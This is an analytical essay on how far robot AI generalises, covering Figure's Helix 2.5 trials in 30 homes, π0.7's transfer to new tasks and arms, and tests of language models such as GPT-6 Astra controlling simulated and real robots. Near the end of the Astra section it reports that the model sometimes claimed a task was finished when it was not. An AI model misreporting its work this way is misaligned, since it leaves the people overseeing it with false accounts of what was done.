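This is why the word "unseen" means little by itself. Ai, Christensen and Su (2026) make this point about robot bodies in *Intelligence Across Embodiments*. They want studies to report how the new robot differs from those in the training data, which control interface it used, and what the method assumed about the task. They also want studies to report what information the policy had about the robot at test time and how much practice it had with it.

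A robot can be "new" to a policy in two senses. It may be new only to the task being tested, because the training data include it doing other tasks. The policy has then had a chance to learn how that robot senses and moves, and only has to combine this with knowledge of the task from other robots. A harder test uses a robot that doesn't appear in the training data at all.

They also distinguish two kinds of success. A policy may make the same movement with different joints, or it may have to find another way to reach the goal. For example, one robot might unfold a garment by shaking it, while another is too slow to shake it and has to unfold it a bit at a time.

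### Thirty rented homes

In September 2026 Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, reported on robots running its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Adcock (2026), its chief executive, announced that they were working there "without any new training". 박 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean summary of Figure's write-up, gives the rules for the three chores:

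- **Toys:** put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy.
- **Towels:** fold four towels and put them in a basket, with a limit of three minutes per towel.
- **Bed:** put two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet at the head of the bed and spread the duvet flat, with a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended as a failure. Figure ran the same trials with a control policy that had the same design and was trained on the same recordings of the chores, but was not pretrained on Index, the company's dataset of human behaviour.

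| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the control's overall rate as 9%, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.

The positions, objects and rooms were new. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and it used an AI model and human reviewers to check that the test toys, towels and bedding did not appear in its recordings of the chores. The chores were familiar, because Figure had fine-tuned the robot's model on recordings of them from other places. The robot's body also stayed the same.

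Figure fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each of the three chores, so no single policy did all of them. If generality is a property of one system, the trials tested three specialized policies built from the same model. Each policy handled a variety of homes, but the trials don't show how many chores any one of them could do.

This is a good experiment because the control had the same examples of the chores, so it resembles the realistic narrow system that a fair comparison needs. The control nearly always failed, so pretraining on human behaviour clearly helped a great deal. Helix 2.5 started from random weights, without the web-trained backbone that VLAs usually have, so its success in new homes cannot come from knowledge in a pretrained language model. But Figure compared Index only against no pretraining, so the result doesn't show whether Index is better than a web-trained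 backbone.

The difference looks smaller when measured by the towel or the toy. Suppose a policy has the same chance p of dealing with each item and the items are independent. It then finishes a chore of n items with probability pⁿ. Working backwards from the results, and counting 14 toys per trial, gives these rough estimates:

| Item | Success per item without Index | Success per item with Index |
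|---|---|---|
| Towel | 54% | 89% |
| Toy | 81% | 94% |

Pretraining made finished chores nearly seven times as common, although the control without pretraining may already have been able to put away most toys. A robot that fails with one toy in 16 will usually fail at least once in a sequence of 14, which also explains why tidying toys had the lowest success rate.

It is harder to judge whether Index made the chores familiar. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report, none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data. But Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day, according to the same report. At that rate, a chore with a 1.90% share would gain about 960 hours of examples a day. Homes may have been familiar too. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure announced that it was building a pretraining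 dataset with Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 residential units.

爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) describes the evaluation as blind. Blinding would matter most for the people who scattered the toys and crumpled the bedding. They followed the same reset rules for both policies, but if they knew which policy came next, they could have unintentionally made the task slightly easier. That is very unlikely to explain a gap of 48 percentage points.

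极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that two people in the industry were unimpressed. Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, said that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and pointed to the many failures. Sunday's own system had succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts at folding clothes (99.1%). Each attempt involved one garment, so the closest comparison is Helix 2.5's estimated 89% per towel. That is still well below Sunday's rate, though folding towels and folding clothes are different tests.

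Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid robots, went further, arguing that the results prove that Figure's method, learning by imitation, does not generalise, because a system that generalises works every time in a new place. This definition conflates generalisation with reliability. A robot that fails 44% of the time both in its own workshop and in a stranger's home is unreliable, but it performs as well in the new place as in the old one.

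Figure has some evidence that its robots are in roughly this position. Its previous model, Helix 02, had to train on data from the place where it would work. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* shows it unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a continuous four-minute run. On one chore, Helix 2.5 succeeded as often across the 30 new homes as Helix 02 had at a single familiar site, with half as much fine-tuning data. Many of the failures therefore probably came from the difficulty of the chore. The comparison is imperfect because the two models had different pretraining, and Helix 2.5 might do better still if it trained on recordings from the house it works in.

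Figure also claims to have found a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of training data and performance. It trained models on one, two, four and eight units of Index data. It used the first three to predict the fourth's error in forecasting the robot's next action, and the prediction was off by only 0.54% of the total change. But the result covers only an eightfold range of data, and a steady fall in forecasting error doesn't show how quickly the success rate would rise from 56% to 90%.

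The 30 homes were also a limited sample. All were in one region, each had only about 14 trials, and a reporter for 极客公园 thought they still looked like well-lit show flats.

### New instructions and new tasks

Ai, Amin and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as putting things away or wiping up a spill. π0.7 followed considerably more of them than the company's two previous models did.

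The team also tested unusual wording. All three models could "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 was much better than the others at picking up "the object I would use to eat soup". A web-trained backbone should help most in cases like this, where a new instruction calls for a familiar movement.

A policy can appear to follow instructions when it is only doing what people usually do in that scene. To check for this, the team gave instructions that reversed the training data. In the recordings, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so the team asked for dishes in the bin and rubbish in the tub. The earlier models struggled with this kind of reversal, and π0.7 did much better. In another test, π0.7 had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though its training data only showed food moving the other way. It needed the image model's pictures to succeed, so the result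 is partly due to the image model.

New tasks depart further from a robot's training. Robots running π0.7 could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, wipe headphones and spin a desk fan, although its developer had collected no data for these tasks. The tasks are short, and each combines familiar kinds of movement with an unfamiliar object.

π0.7 needed help with longer tasks. It failed when simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but it could do much of the job when a person coached it with instructions like "open the air fryer". The person planned the steps and π0.7 carried them out, similar to how Waymo's staff and cars divide the work. The team then used the coaching sessions to train a second model to give the instructions. On five tasks, the two models together did roughly as well as π0.7 with its human coach. This training required no new recordings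 of arm movements, but it meant that the order of steps was no longer new to the system.

A demonstration can also supply the plan. In August 2026 the robotics company Generalist showed its GEN-1.5 model repeating a short task after a single demonstration. This belongs at the new-task step of the scale, but it isn't zero-shot for the task, because the demonstration gives the model the goal, the objects and the order of the steps. If this is in-context learning, a person could teach a robot a chore without retraining it. The result shows more breadth the further the tasks can be from anything in training. Copying a new sequence of familiar grasps requires much less generalization than copying a movement the model has never made.

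Ai, Amin and colleagues acknowledge a similar uncertainty in their results. Their dataset is so large and varied that they can't be certain which tasks are unseen. Air fryers and toasters like the ones in the tests, for example, appear in some videos of people and in data from other groups. The team reports success rates often above 90% for tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. This drop suggests that the new tasks were less familiar. The success rates on new tasks also suggest that the policy wasn't just replaying recordings, since such a policy would do far worse on tasks it had no recordings of.

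One of their experiments gives better evidence on where this ability comes from. They trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. Both versions had the same amount of data, but the first did substantially worse on new short tasks. Practice at many household tasks therefore helped with new ones, which is the kind of transfer that matters for generality.

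π0.7 is also a single policy, which makes its breadth easier to credit than that of Helix 2.5. One set of weights made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes about as well as the company's separate specialist policies did. Part of this was inheritance, because the training data included recordings of those specialists at work.

### New bodies

Physical Intelligence had recorded most of its laundry-folding data with a pair of small, light arms. The team had π0.7 fold T-shirts with two UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier and harder to control precisely. The company had no recordings of these arms folding laundry.

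π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. For comparison, the team recruited ten of its most experienced robot operators, who had averaged 375 hours of practice but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. On a measure that gives credit for partial progress, they were somewhat further ahead, with 90.9% against 85.6%.

The operators are a sensible comparison because they also had to transfer a skill from one robot to another. But they were controlling an awkward machine remotely on their first attempts, and would presumably have improved with practice. The result doesn't mean that π0.7 folds shirts as well as a person does by hand.

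This is the easier kind of new-robot test by the standards of Ai, Christensen and Su. The company had already used the UR5e for other tasks, such as putting a bag in a backpack, so π0.7 had data on how the arms move. It also had data on shirt-folding, but not on the UR5e.

Still, π0.7 used different methods on the UR5e to reach the same goals as on the small robot. The operators of the small arms usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, while π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the UR5e better. Another test was to put a shirt in a bag. On the small robot, one arm held the bag open while the other put the shirt in. With only one UR5e arm, π0.7 used the arm's greater height to lower the shirt in from above.

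π0.7's behavior also counts against a prediction in Stulp and colleagues' survey. They rank transfer by how abstract it is, from repeating an action, through repeating its result, to pursuing new goals with an understanding of the world. They put policies that output joint positions at the bottom and say this form of output inherently limits how well a policy can reproduce a result with a different body. Yet π0.7 was outputting joint positions when it changed its grip and its way of filling the bag. Perhaps the rest of its training matters more than the form of its output. Its folding also improved with generated pictures of the next stage of the job, which show a result without specifying which joints should move.

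Other researchers are working on controlling robots that were not in the training data. *RDT2*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a model intended to control different robots without retraining. Its developers collected over 10,000 hours of demonstrations from people using a handheld device. Ai, Christensen and Su explain that data from such devices carry over to a robot because its gripper matches the one the person held. So even when most of the arm is new to the model, the gripper is the same type used in the demonstrations.

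They also report that policies trained in simulation have transferred to unseen bodies in walking and dexterous manipulation. In walking, training on more kinds of body has led to broader generalisation than collecting more data from the same ones. This resembles the π0.7 experiment, in which removing varied tasks did more harm than removing random ones. Existing robot datasets contain only about a hundred bodies, and simulation could multiply that number.

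### The work left on a new robot

A success rate doesn't reveal how much work engineers did before the trial began. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, use the term "embodiment gap" for the distance between what robots can share, such as a model or a dataset, and what a particular robot needs before it can act. They identify four kinds of work that often remain:

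- **Connecting plans to skills.** A model may output "lift the cup" when the robot has no routine for lifting cups.
- **Calibration.** The same command can produce different movements on two robots, so engineers have to match the model's output to the robot's controller.
- **Contact and force.** A hand with a different number of fingers touches the cup in different places and may need another grip.
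- **Safety and recovery.** The robot has to stop safely when something goes wrong, then try again or resume.

Three researchers classified 21 systems and groups of methods by where most of the remaining work lay, and put none under safety and recovery. Domae and colleagues take this to mean that safe stopping and recovery are not yet a central research topic for these models, not that the problem is solved. The classification involved a lot of judgement. All three researchers agreed about the remaining work for only 10 of the 21, though most disagreements were between neighbouring categories.

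In the Helix 2.5 trials, the robots could correct some mistakes, for example by stepping back or walking to the other side of the bed. But people were ready to intervene for safety, and a customer's home would normally have nobody in that role. Counting each intervention as a failure avoids inflating the success rate, although a customer still wouldn't know what the robot would have done if nobody had stepped in.

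The gap also affects how much breadth to credit to the model. If engineers spend weeks calibrating a new arm and adjusting its grip, some of the adaptation is theirs. A policy that worked on the same arm without that preparation would have shown more breadth, even with the same success rate. The π0.7 team did no extra training for the shirt-folding test, which strengthens the evidence for breadth, but the test used a UR5e, which the company already had running.

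### How far the breadth extends

These systems can work in new rooms and with new objects, and π0.7 can also handle unfamiliar wording, some new tasks and some new pairings of task and robot. Within household manipulation, then, they are no longer narrow in the way that Swift or Ace is. The two best-controlled experiments, on Index and on varied tasks, suggest that broad experience of handling things causes part of this success.

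Every step on the scale of novelty, however, involves the same kind of work. The robots pick up, place, fold, wipe, open and pour, mostly in jobs that last a few minutes. None of these trials tested them in an entirely new domain, such as diagnosing why a boiler has stopped or working out whether a repair bill is correct. People who can tidy a room can usually also read a bill, but, as with motor skill and g, that link need not hold for machines. The trials don't show that such abilities are missing either. Testing for them requires different experiments, either on how robot training affects a model's other abilities or on how well general-purpose models control robots without such training.

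Commercial interests affect nearly all the numbers. Figure, Physical Intelligence and Generalist each reported on their own models, and Figure's critics are developing their own robots. According to 极客公园, Figure is valued at $39 billion and has committed $3.5 billion to computing power because it expects more data to keep improving its robots. Figure's report is still more informative than a typical demonstration video, because it includes the failures and a control. But the company chose the chores, the region and the homes. An outside group could learn a lot by choosing those itself and adding a few jobs that the developers hadn't prepared for.

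## Whether language models can control robots

The household trials tested policies that had learned from recordings of physical work. Other experiments connect a robot to a general-purpose language model, which learned mostly from text and images, and test whether the model can use the robot. This is the most direct test of whether competence gained without a body carries over to the physical world. The results changed a great deal during 2026 and depend heavily on the control interface.

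### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, gave several language models control of simulated robots, including an arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, and of one real robot dog. They used four interfaces:

| Interface | What the model does | What does the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses each torque, force or small hand movement | Very little |
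| Programming | Writes a Python program that controls the robot | The program reacts while the robot moves |
| Training a policy | Designs the rewards and the training | The trained policy moves the joints |
| Supervising a policy | Gives high-level commands, or edits a policy's proposed movements | A policy trained by someone else moves the joints |

In the direct-control tests, the simulator paused while the model generated each command. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every few seconds. The scores therefore show what the models could do if speed didn't matter.

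Even so, direct control mostly failed. On 40 simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, each model received camera images and force readings after every movement and chose how the arm's hand should move next. The models completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completing the most. Newer models usually got further than older ones before failing, for example by reaching the right object and gripping it. No model ever got the humanoid to stand up from the floor.

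The models did better when they could write a program. Several wrote controllers that balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to show stable balance. A program can react many times a second, so the model only has to understand the problem beforehand.

Success rose much further when the language models supervised a policy, though mostly because of the policy. On the kitchen tasks, the researchers paired each language model with MolmoAct, a VLA, and let the model accept, change or replace MolmoAct's proposed movements. Every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone, since the language models often overrode good proposals. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, some of the language models helped, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share.

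A small tool that put a red cross on the image from the camera in the robot's hand improved direct control surprisingly much. The model could move the cross to identify the object under it and get its distance. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps of the whole scene contained similar information but made little difference. A compass reading similarly helped the models steer the four-legged robot. The models apparently could often work out what to do but had trouble working out where things were, and tools that provided one specific piece of information at a time partly fixed this.

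*Claude plays robotics* also describes an informal test in which models had to walk the real robot dog once around an office, using only its camera. The dog already had software for walking, so the models only had to steer. Every model failed, whatever tools the researchers added. Some went past the opening to a corridor, and others wrongly judged that they had turned into it. In other runs with the real dog, Claude Opus 4.6 misjudged a small bin as safely to one side and walked straight into it, and Grok 4.1 Fast charged at a glass door because its target was reflected there. People navigate like this with very little effort, so on a difficulty scale based on human effort, these failures would count heavily against the models' generality.

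*Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from tests in simulation, which is that general-purpose agents are good enough for manipulation tasks where planning is the main difficulty. This is compatible with Anthropic's low scores, because the kitchen tasks needed little planning and a lot of accurate movement.

### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic's earlier *Project Fetch* (2025) tested programming more than movement. Eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. They worked in two teams, only one of which could use Claude. That team took about half as long as the other on the tasks it completed.

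Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*'s second phase, had Claude Opus 4.7 do the work alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, which included connecting to the dog's camera and other sensors, the results were:

| Who did the tasks | Total time |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
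| People with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone (average of three trials) | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.1, which had helped the human team less than a year earlier, could not do these tasks alone. Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement to general scaling and say Anthropic had made no concerted effort to make its models better at robotics.

This is a good example of transfer from language and code to work with a robot, but the work was mostly software engineering, since the dog's maker had already solved walking. When Opus 4.7 tried to program the dog to nudge the ball back to the starting point, it got the dog behind the ball but then controlled it too poorly to finish. The human volunteers had also failed to program this step, although they managed it by hand after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience did program it. So Opus 4.7 was weaker than an expert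 at this, but how it compares with ordinary people is less clear.

### How GPT-6 Astra acts as a policy

The results improved sharply in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model whose ARC-AGI-3 scores ARC Prize had found so dependent on memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot with two arms. They did no fine-tuning and put no trained robot policy between Astra and the arms. Astra controlled the robot through a loop with four steps:

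1. Astra receives images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, the positions of both hands, and the text of everything it has done so far.
2. It chooses a target, such as a position for the right hand and how far to open the gripper, and writes a short note giving its reason.
3. Ordinary software checks that the arm can reach the target, calculates the joint angles and carries out the movement.
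4. The software sends new images and reports how far the hand ended up from the target, and the loop begins again.

Astra could repeat this loop up to 100 times in each trial. It had no ready-made command for picking something up. It also had no depth measurements, so it had to estimate distances from the images. Astra therefore controlled where the hands went, when they closed and what they did after a mistake, but not how the joints bent or how the robot reacted during a movement.

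The trials were zero-shot in the sense that Astra received no demonstrations of the tasks. It did receive a written description of each task and its scoring, and some general advice about using the arms, such as moving an idle wrist camera to get a better view.

### An uneven winner

Astra succeeded 22.48% of the time on average across 2,100 trials, which put it above all 40 robot policies on RoboDojo's public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, got 0.88% through the same interface. DeepSeek-Flash, a model from another company, got 1.92% in a shorter test.

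Astra's overall lead of about three percentage points over DM0.5, the best robot policy, hides very large differences between the five groups of tasks:

| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best robot policy in that group | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 0% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% | 0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 1.7% |
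| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% | 2.8% |

The open tasks depend on language or pictures. In one, the robot has to solve an equation with blocks. Astra did this in 40% of trials, and none of the 40 policies ever did. In one of the generalisation tasks, the robot arranges digits to make the largest possible number, which Astra did in 60% of trials and the best policy did in 4.7%. But Astra built a tower of blocks in only 2% of trials, compared with 78.7% for the best policy, and never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best policy did in 59.3% of trials.

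A mahjong task most clearly shows the difference between choosing a move and carrying it out. In at least one trial, Astra correctly chose the tile that matched its opponent's play but failed to carry out the move with the robot's hands. It didn't complete the task in any of its 50 attempts, while the best policy completed it 90% of the time.

Astra's first place therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If RoboDojo had included only precision and long-sequence tasks, Astra would have averaged about 6%, and a policy called GalaxeaVLA about 26%. The invented text model's generality also depended on its mix of tasks.

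The open tasks are still the most informative about generality. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tasks come with no demonstrations of their own, so the robot policies couldn't train on examples of them. The robot policies did far better than GPT-5.5 on tasks they had examples for, but almost as badly on the open tasks, where even GPT-5.5 did slightly better than DM0.5. Astra had no examples for any task and did about as well on the open group as on the generalisation group.

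The comparison has some weaknesses. Nobody reran the robot policies with the written task descriptions the language models received, although it isn't clear how much those policies could have used them. Zhang and colleagues also ran everything in one simulator. Some of Astra's failures may come from the interface, because a single target for the hand is a poor way to express a continuous movement such as pouring.

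Astra seemed able to correct itself within a trial. Zhang and colleagues interfered with its inputs or movements in eight scenes where it had already picked up the right object. When they turned the images upside down, it still succeeded in all eight. When they reversed the direction of all its coordinates, it succeeded in four, and in one of those it noted that it had confused forwards with backwards and changed course. When they shifted every movement by a random distance averaging 10 cm, it succeeded in three. Eight scenes is a very small sample, and no robot policy faced the same interference, so these trials don't show that self-correction is unique to language models.

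### Demonstrations and ten times the steps

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve Astra's performance on its weak groups by showing it one demonstration per task, recorded with the objects in different places. Its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration consisted of images and hand positions, and to 12.9% when it was a written description. They suggest that Astra may have copied positions that were wrong for the new scene, or that a demonstration can't help much when Astra already knows what to do but can't do it precisely.

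Cai and colleagues gave Astra much more help and got much better results. Their October 2026 study covered 12 benchmarks. Astra first studied each task's training demonstrations, where the benchmark had them, and then prepared a package of notes, sample movements, reference pictures and small programs. The researchers froze this package before testing and let Astra use up to ten times the official number of steps.

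With both kinds of help, Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo, 87.3% on DexJoCo (a test with robot hands), and more than 95% on a family of simpler household tasks. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate on RoboDojo. After missing an object, Astra would change its approach and try again, but the official step limit had often stopped it partway through.

These higher scores may add little to the evidence for generality, because the demonstrations put Astra in roughly the same position as the robot policies, which train on the same data. A narrow system might also do well after studying examples of a task. The results for individual groups support this concern. The open tasks were among Astra's best when it had no demonstrations for any task, but they became its worst once it had ten times the steps and packages built from demonstrations of the other tasks.

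However, Astra wrote those packages itself. It chose what to keep from the recordings and which programs to write for arms, humanoids and hands with many joints, whereas the Duke harness for ARC-AGI-3 contained human insight into the games. A robot policy also learns from demonstrations, but engineers set up its training. Astra's ability to turn unfamiliar data into a working method without any change to its weights is a fairly general skill, even if each package is narrow.

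Cai and colleagues compare against published results obtained under the official step limits, which don't show how the robot policies would have done with ten times the steps. A policy that can't tell when it has failed might gain little from the extra steps, but that needs testing.

Astra also made some mistakes that extra steps couldn't undo. In one trial it knocked over a cup, stood it up again and went on pouring, although much of the liquid was already on the table. In another, it put away a laptop and hung a pair of headphones on their stand, then went back to adjust one earcup and pulled the headphones off. It also sometimes reported that a task was finished when it wasn't.

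### Dividing the work with a trained policy

Because Astra and the robot policies are good at different things, several teams have combined them. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot compared Astra working alone with Astra supervising Physical Intelligence's π0.5. In the combined system, π0.5 proposes a stretch of movement, and Astra either runs the first part or substitutes its own short correction.

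On ten RoboDojo tasks with identical starting scenes, Astra succeeded in 26% of trials alone and 48% with π0.5. In the combined trials, π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the movement and Astra 14.4%, but these shares are a poor measure of how much each contributed to success. In one trial on another test, the robot was about to let go of a disk too early. Astra lowered the disk until it touched the stack, then handed control back to π0.5 to release it. The trial would probably have failed without this correction, which took very few steps.

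Galbot's experiment with household tasks in a simulator called RoboCasa separates tasks that π0.5 had trained on from tasks that it hadn't:

| Tasks | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills, in π0.5's training | 52% | 28% | 52% |
| Combined skills, in π0.5's training | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| Combined skills, not in π0.5's training | 4% | 56% | 36% |

Each figure comes from only 25 trials, and the three groups may differ in difficulty for other reasons. Still, the results follow the same pattern as those on RoboDojo. The trained policy was strong on familiar skills and nearly useless on unfamiliar combinations, where Astra did best without it. Astra seems to do worse with a poor suggestion than with none, as Anthropic's researchers might have expected from MolmoAct's failures on new tasks.

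Other tests show that Astra's direct physical skill is still narrow. Galbot had it turn a block continuously in a robot hand. Astra never dropped the block, but kept it at the intended angle only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a policy trained for that one job. Turning an object in the hand requires some fingers to let go and take a new hold while others support the object, and Astra mostly held on. It was also bad at producing whole-body movements for a humanoid. In five successive attempts at one obstacle course, it never reached the goal, while a specialised planner reached it in 13 seconds.

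When software handled the walking, Astra was good at finding its way. It followed spoken-style route instructions through simulated buildings successfully 92% of the time, compared with 72% for the best specialist in Galbot's comparison. When it had to search for an object without a route, it succeeded in 82% of trials in one set of buildings and 56% in another, often after long detours. These results look much better than the failed walk around Anthropic's office, but Astra is a later model and was tested in a simulator, where every step covers exactly the intended distance.

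Small changes to the interface alter the scores even when Astra does all the deciding. In Cai and colleagues' own version of RoboDojo control, which differs somewhat from that of Zhang and colleagues, the success rates were:

| What Astra specifies | Success |
|---|---|
| The angle of each joint | 9.7% |
| A position for the hand | 15.6% |
| A direction and distance for the hand | 18.1% |
| Between one and four hand positions at a time, as it chooses | 20.0% |
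| A hand position, after studying demonstrations | 29.7% |
| Edits to π0.5's proposals, after studying demonstrations | 54.2% |

Astra's weights are the same in every row. It does best when it can work with places and directions and leave the joints to another system, which is roughly how people think about reaching for a cup. Someone could make Astra look like a good or bad robot controller by choosing which row to report. The figure for hand positions without demonstrations is probably the best measure of Astra alone, because the rest of the control requires only simple geometry.

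### What failed to carry over to real robots

Cai and colleagues also tested Astra on eight real robot set-ups, including single arms, pairs of arms, wheeled robots and a humanoid. Astra had no demonstrations this time, but a person gave it written information such as camera positions and joint limits. It usually had up to an hour for each trial.

Picking up and placing rigid objects worked in 17 of 18 trials. Folding a cloth worked in two of four trials on one arm, and searching rooms with a wheeled robot worked in nine of 23. Astra failed to insert a plug in all 11 attempts, on three robots. The pattern was the same in simulation, so simulation correctly predicted which tasks would be hard.

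Astra succeeded at one task by moving a camera to get a better view, which robot policies may not be able to do. It had to put a flower into a vase with a two-armed robot, but the hand holding the stem blocked its own camera's view. Astra moved the other arm until that arm's camera had a view into the vase, then put the flower in. Human demonstrators usually watch the scene with their own eyes, so their recordings rarely show a robot moving a camera to see better, and a policy trained on those recordings has few examples to learn from.

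The large gains from extra steps in simulation did not carry over to real robots. A simulated robot can miss an object 30 times without consequences, but a real one could trigger a protective stop and end the trial if its gripper touched the table. Repeated attempts also overheated motors, which ended both trials in which a wheeled humanoid robot had to collect flowers. Real robots also often have no demonstrations for a new task, so people had to help. With one pair of robot hands, Astra failed all three attempts to grasp objects. After a person wrote grasping routines for the hands, it succeeded in three out of three, so much of the improvement came from that person's work.

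Zhang and colleagues had worse results. They stopped their official test on real robots because Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Only one of the 33 trials they kept was a full success. The trials come from an interrupted test and include many precise tasks, so this success rate isn't a fair estimate of Astra's reliability. But the test is strong evidence that a good score in simulation doesn't make a model safe to connect to a robot.

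### Newer models and the laundry

By November 2026 newer models were controlling a more complicated body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

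| Model | Score out of 100, with partial credit | Full successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. In the navigation task, every model walked the robot to its goal in every trial. Fitting the part tests more than thinking, because it also takes fairly accurate movement.

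Yet the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 trials, and they put no laundry in the washing machine. A person would find either job easier than working out a checkmate, which was another of the ten tasks. Cloth is particularly hard for a model that plans one hand position after another, because cloth changes shape as the robot pulls it and can't be described by a single position. By contrast, Figure's Helix 2.5 policies, which were trained on recordings of towel folding, could fold four towels in most of their trials in strangers' homes.

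The test shows that models from more than one company can now control a simulated humanoid competently. It also lets models practice, so it measures something closer to Chollet's idea of acquiring a new skill from limited experience. But a model can write programs during practice and use them later, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 mazes, so each score reflects both the model and the code it wrote.

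### What the gap between GPT-5.5 and Astra implies

GPT-5.5 could write working software and answer expert questions, but it succeeded in fewer than 1% of RoboDojo trials. Its broad competence in language was not enough for it to control a robot.

Astra is evidence against the opposite view, that controlling a robot requires a system built for it. Zhang and colleagues did no robot-specific fine-tuning, and Astra still beat 40 policies that had it. A general-purpose model can therefore be both broadly competent in language and moderately competent with robot arms. It is harder to say whether Astra's competence in language produced its competence with robot arms.

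The size of the gap may be misleading. Suppose that a task takes 15 moves, that all of them have to go right, and that each does so with probability p. The chance of finishing is then p¹⁵. Working backwards from the two success rates gives:

GPT-5.5: p¹⁵ = 0.0088, so p ≈ 0.73

GPT-6 Astra: p¹⁵ = 0.2248, so p ≈ 0.905

A model that gets 73% of its moves right would almost never finish, while one that gets 90.5% right would finish more than a fifth of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real trials allow some mistakes. But they show that a steady improvement in accuracy could produce a 25-fold difference in success without any entirely new ability.

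The improvement did not simply follow overall competence either. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Artificial Analysis's finding that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on its broad intelligence index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. If general competence alone determined skill with robots, GPT-5.6 Sol should do about as well as Astra on RoboDojo. Testing it there would cost less than most robot experiments, and if it did badly, something more specific than general competence would have to explain Astra's success.

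Better spatial judgement is a plausible explanation. A model that learns to operate a computer has to look at a screen, choose a point to click and check what happened, and Astra controlled the arms in much the same way. Anthropic's red cross supports this explanation, since help with locating objects was enough to raise Mythos Preview's success fivefold. Astra's profile also supports it, because better judgement of positions should help most with picking up and arranging rigid objects, and least with pouring, inserting and turning things in the hand, where contact and timing matter more. If this is right, the ability that carried over was a specific skill with many uses, learned through digital practice without any robot.

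Another possibility is that Astra's training data included robot recordings or material from the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues couldn't rule this out because Astra's weights and training data aren't public. Astra poured liquid into a cup in 4% of trials, compared with 42% for the best policy, and a model that had learned from many robot recordings should probably have done better. But it got more partial credit for folding clothes than any of the four leading policies, and robotics companies record a lot of folding, so it may have learned from such recordings. Anthropic's statement that it made no special effort on robotics makes hidden robot data seem less necessary as an explanation, although the statement covers only Claude.

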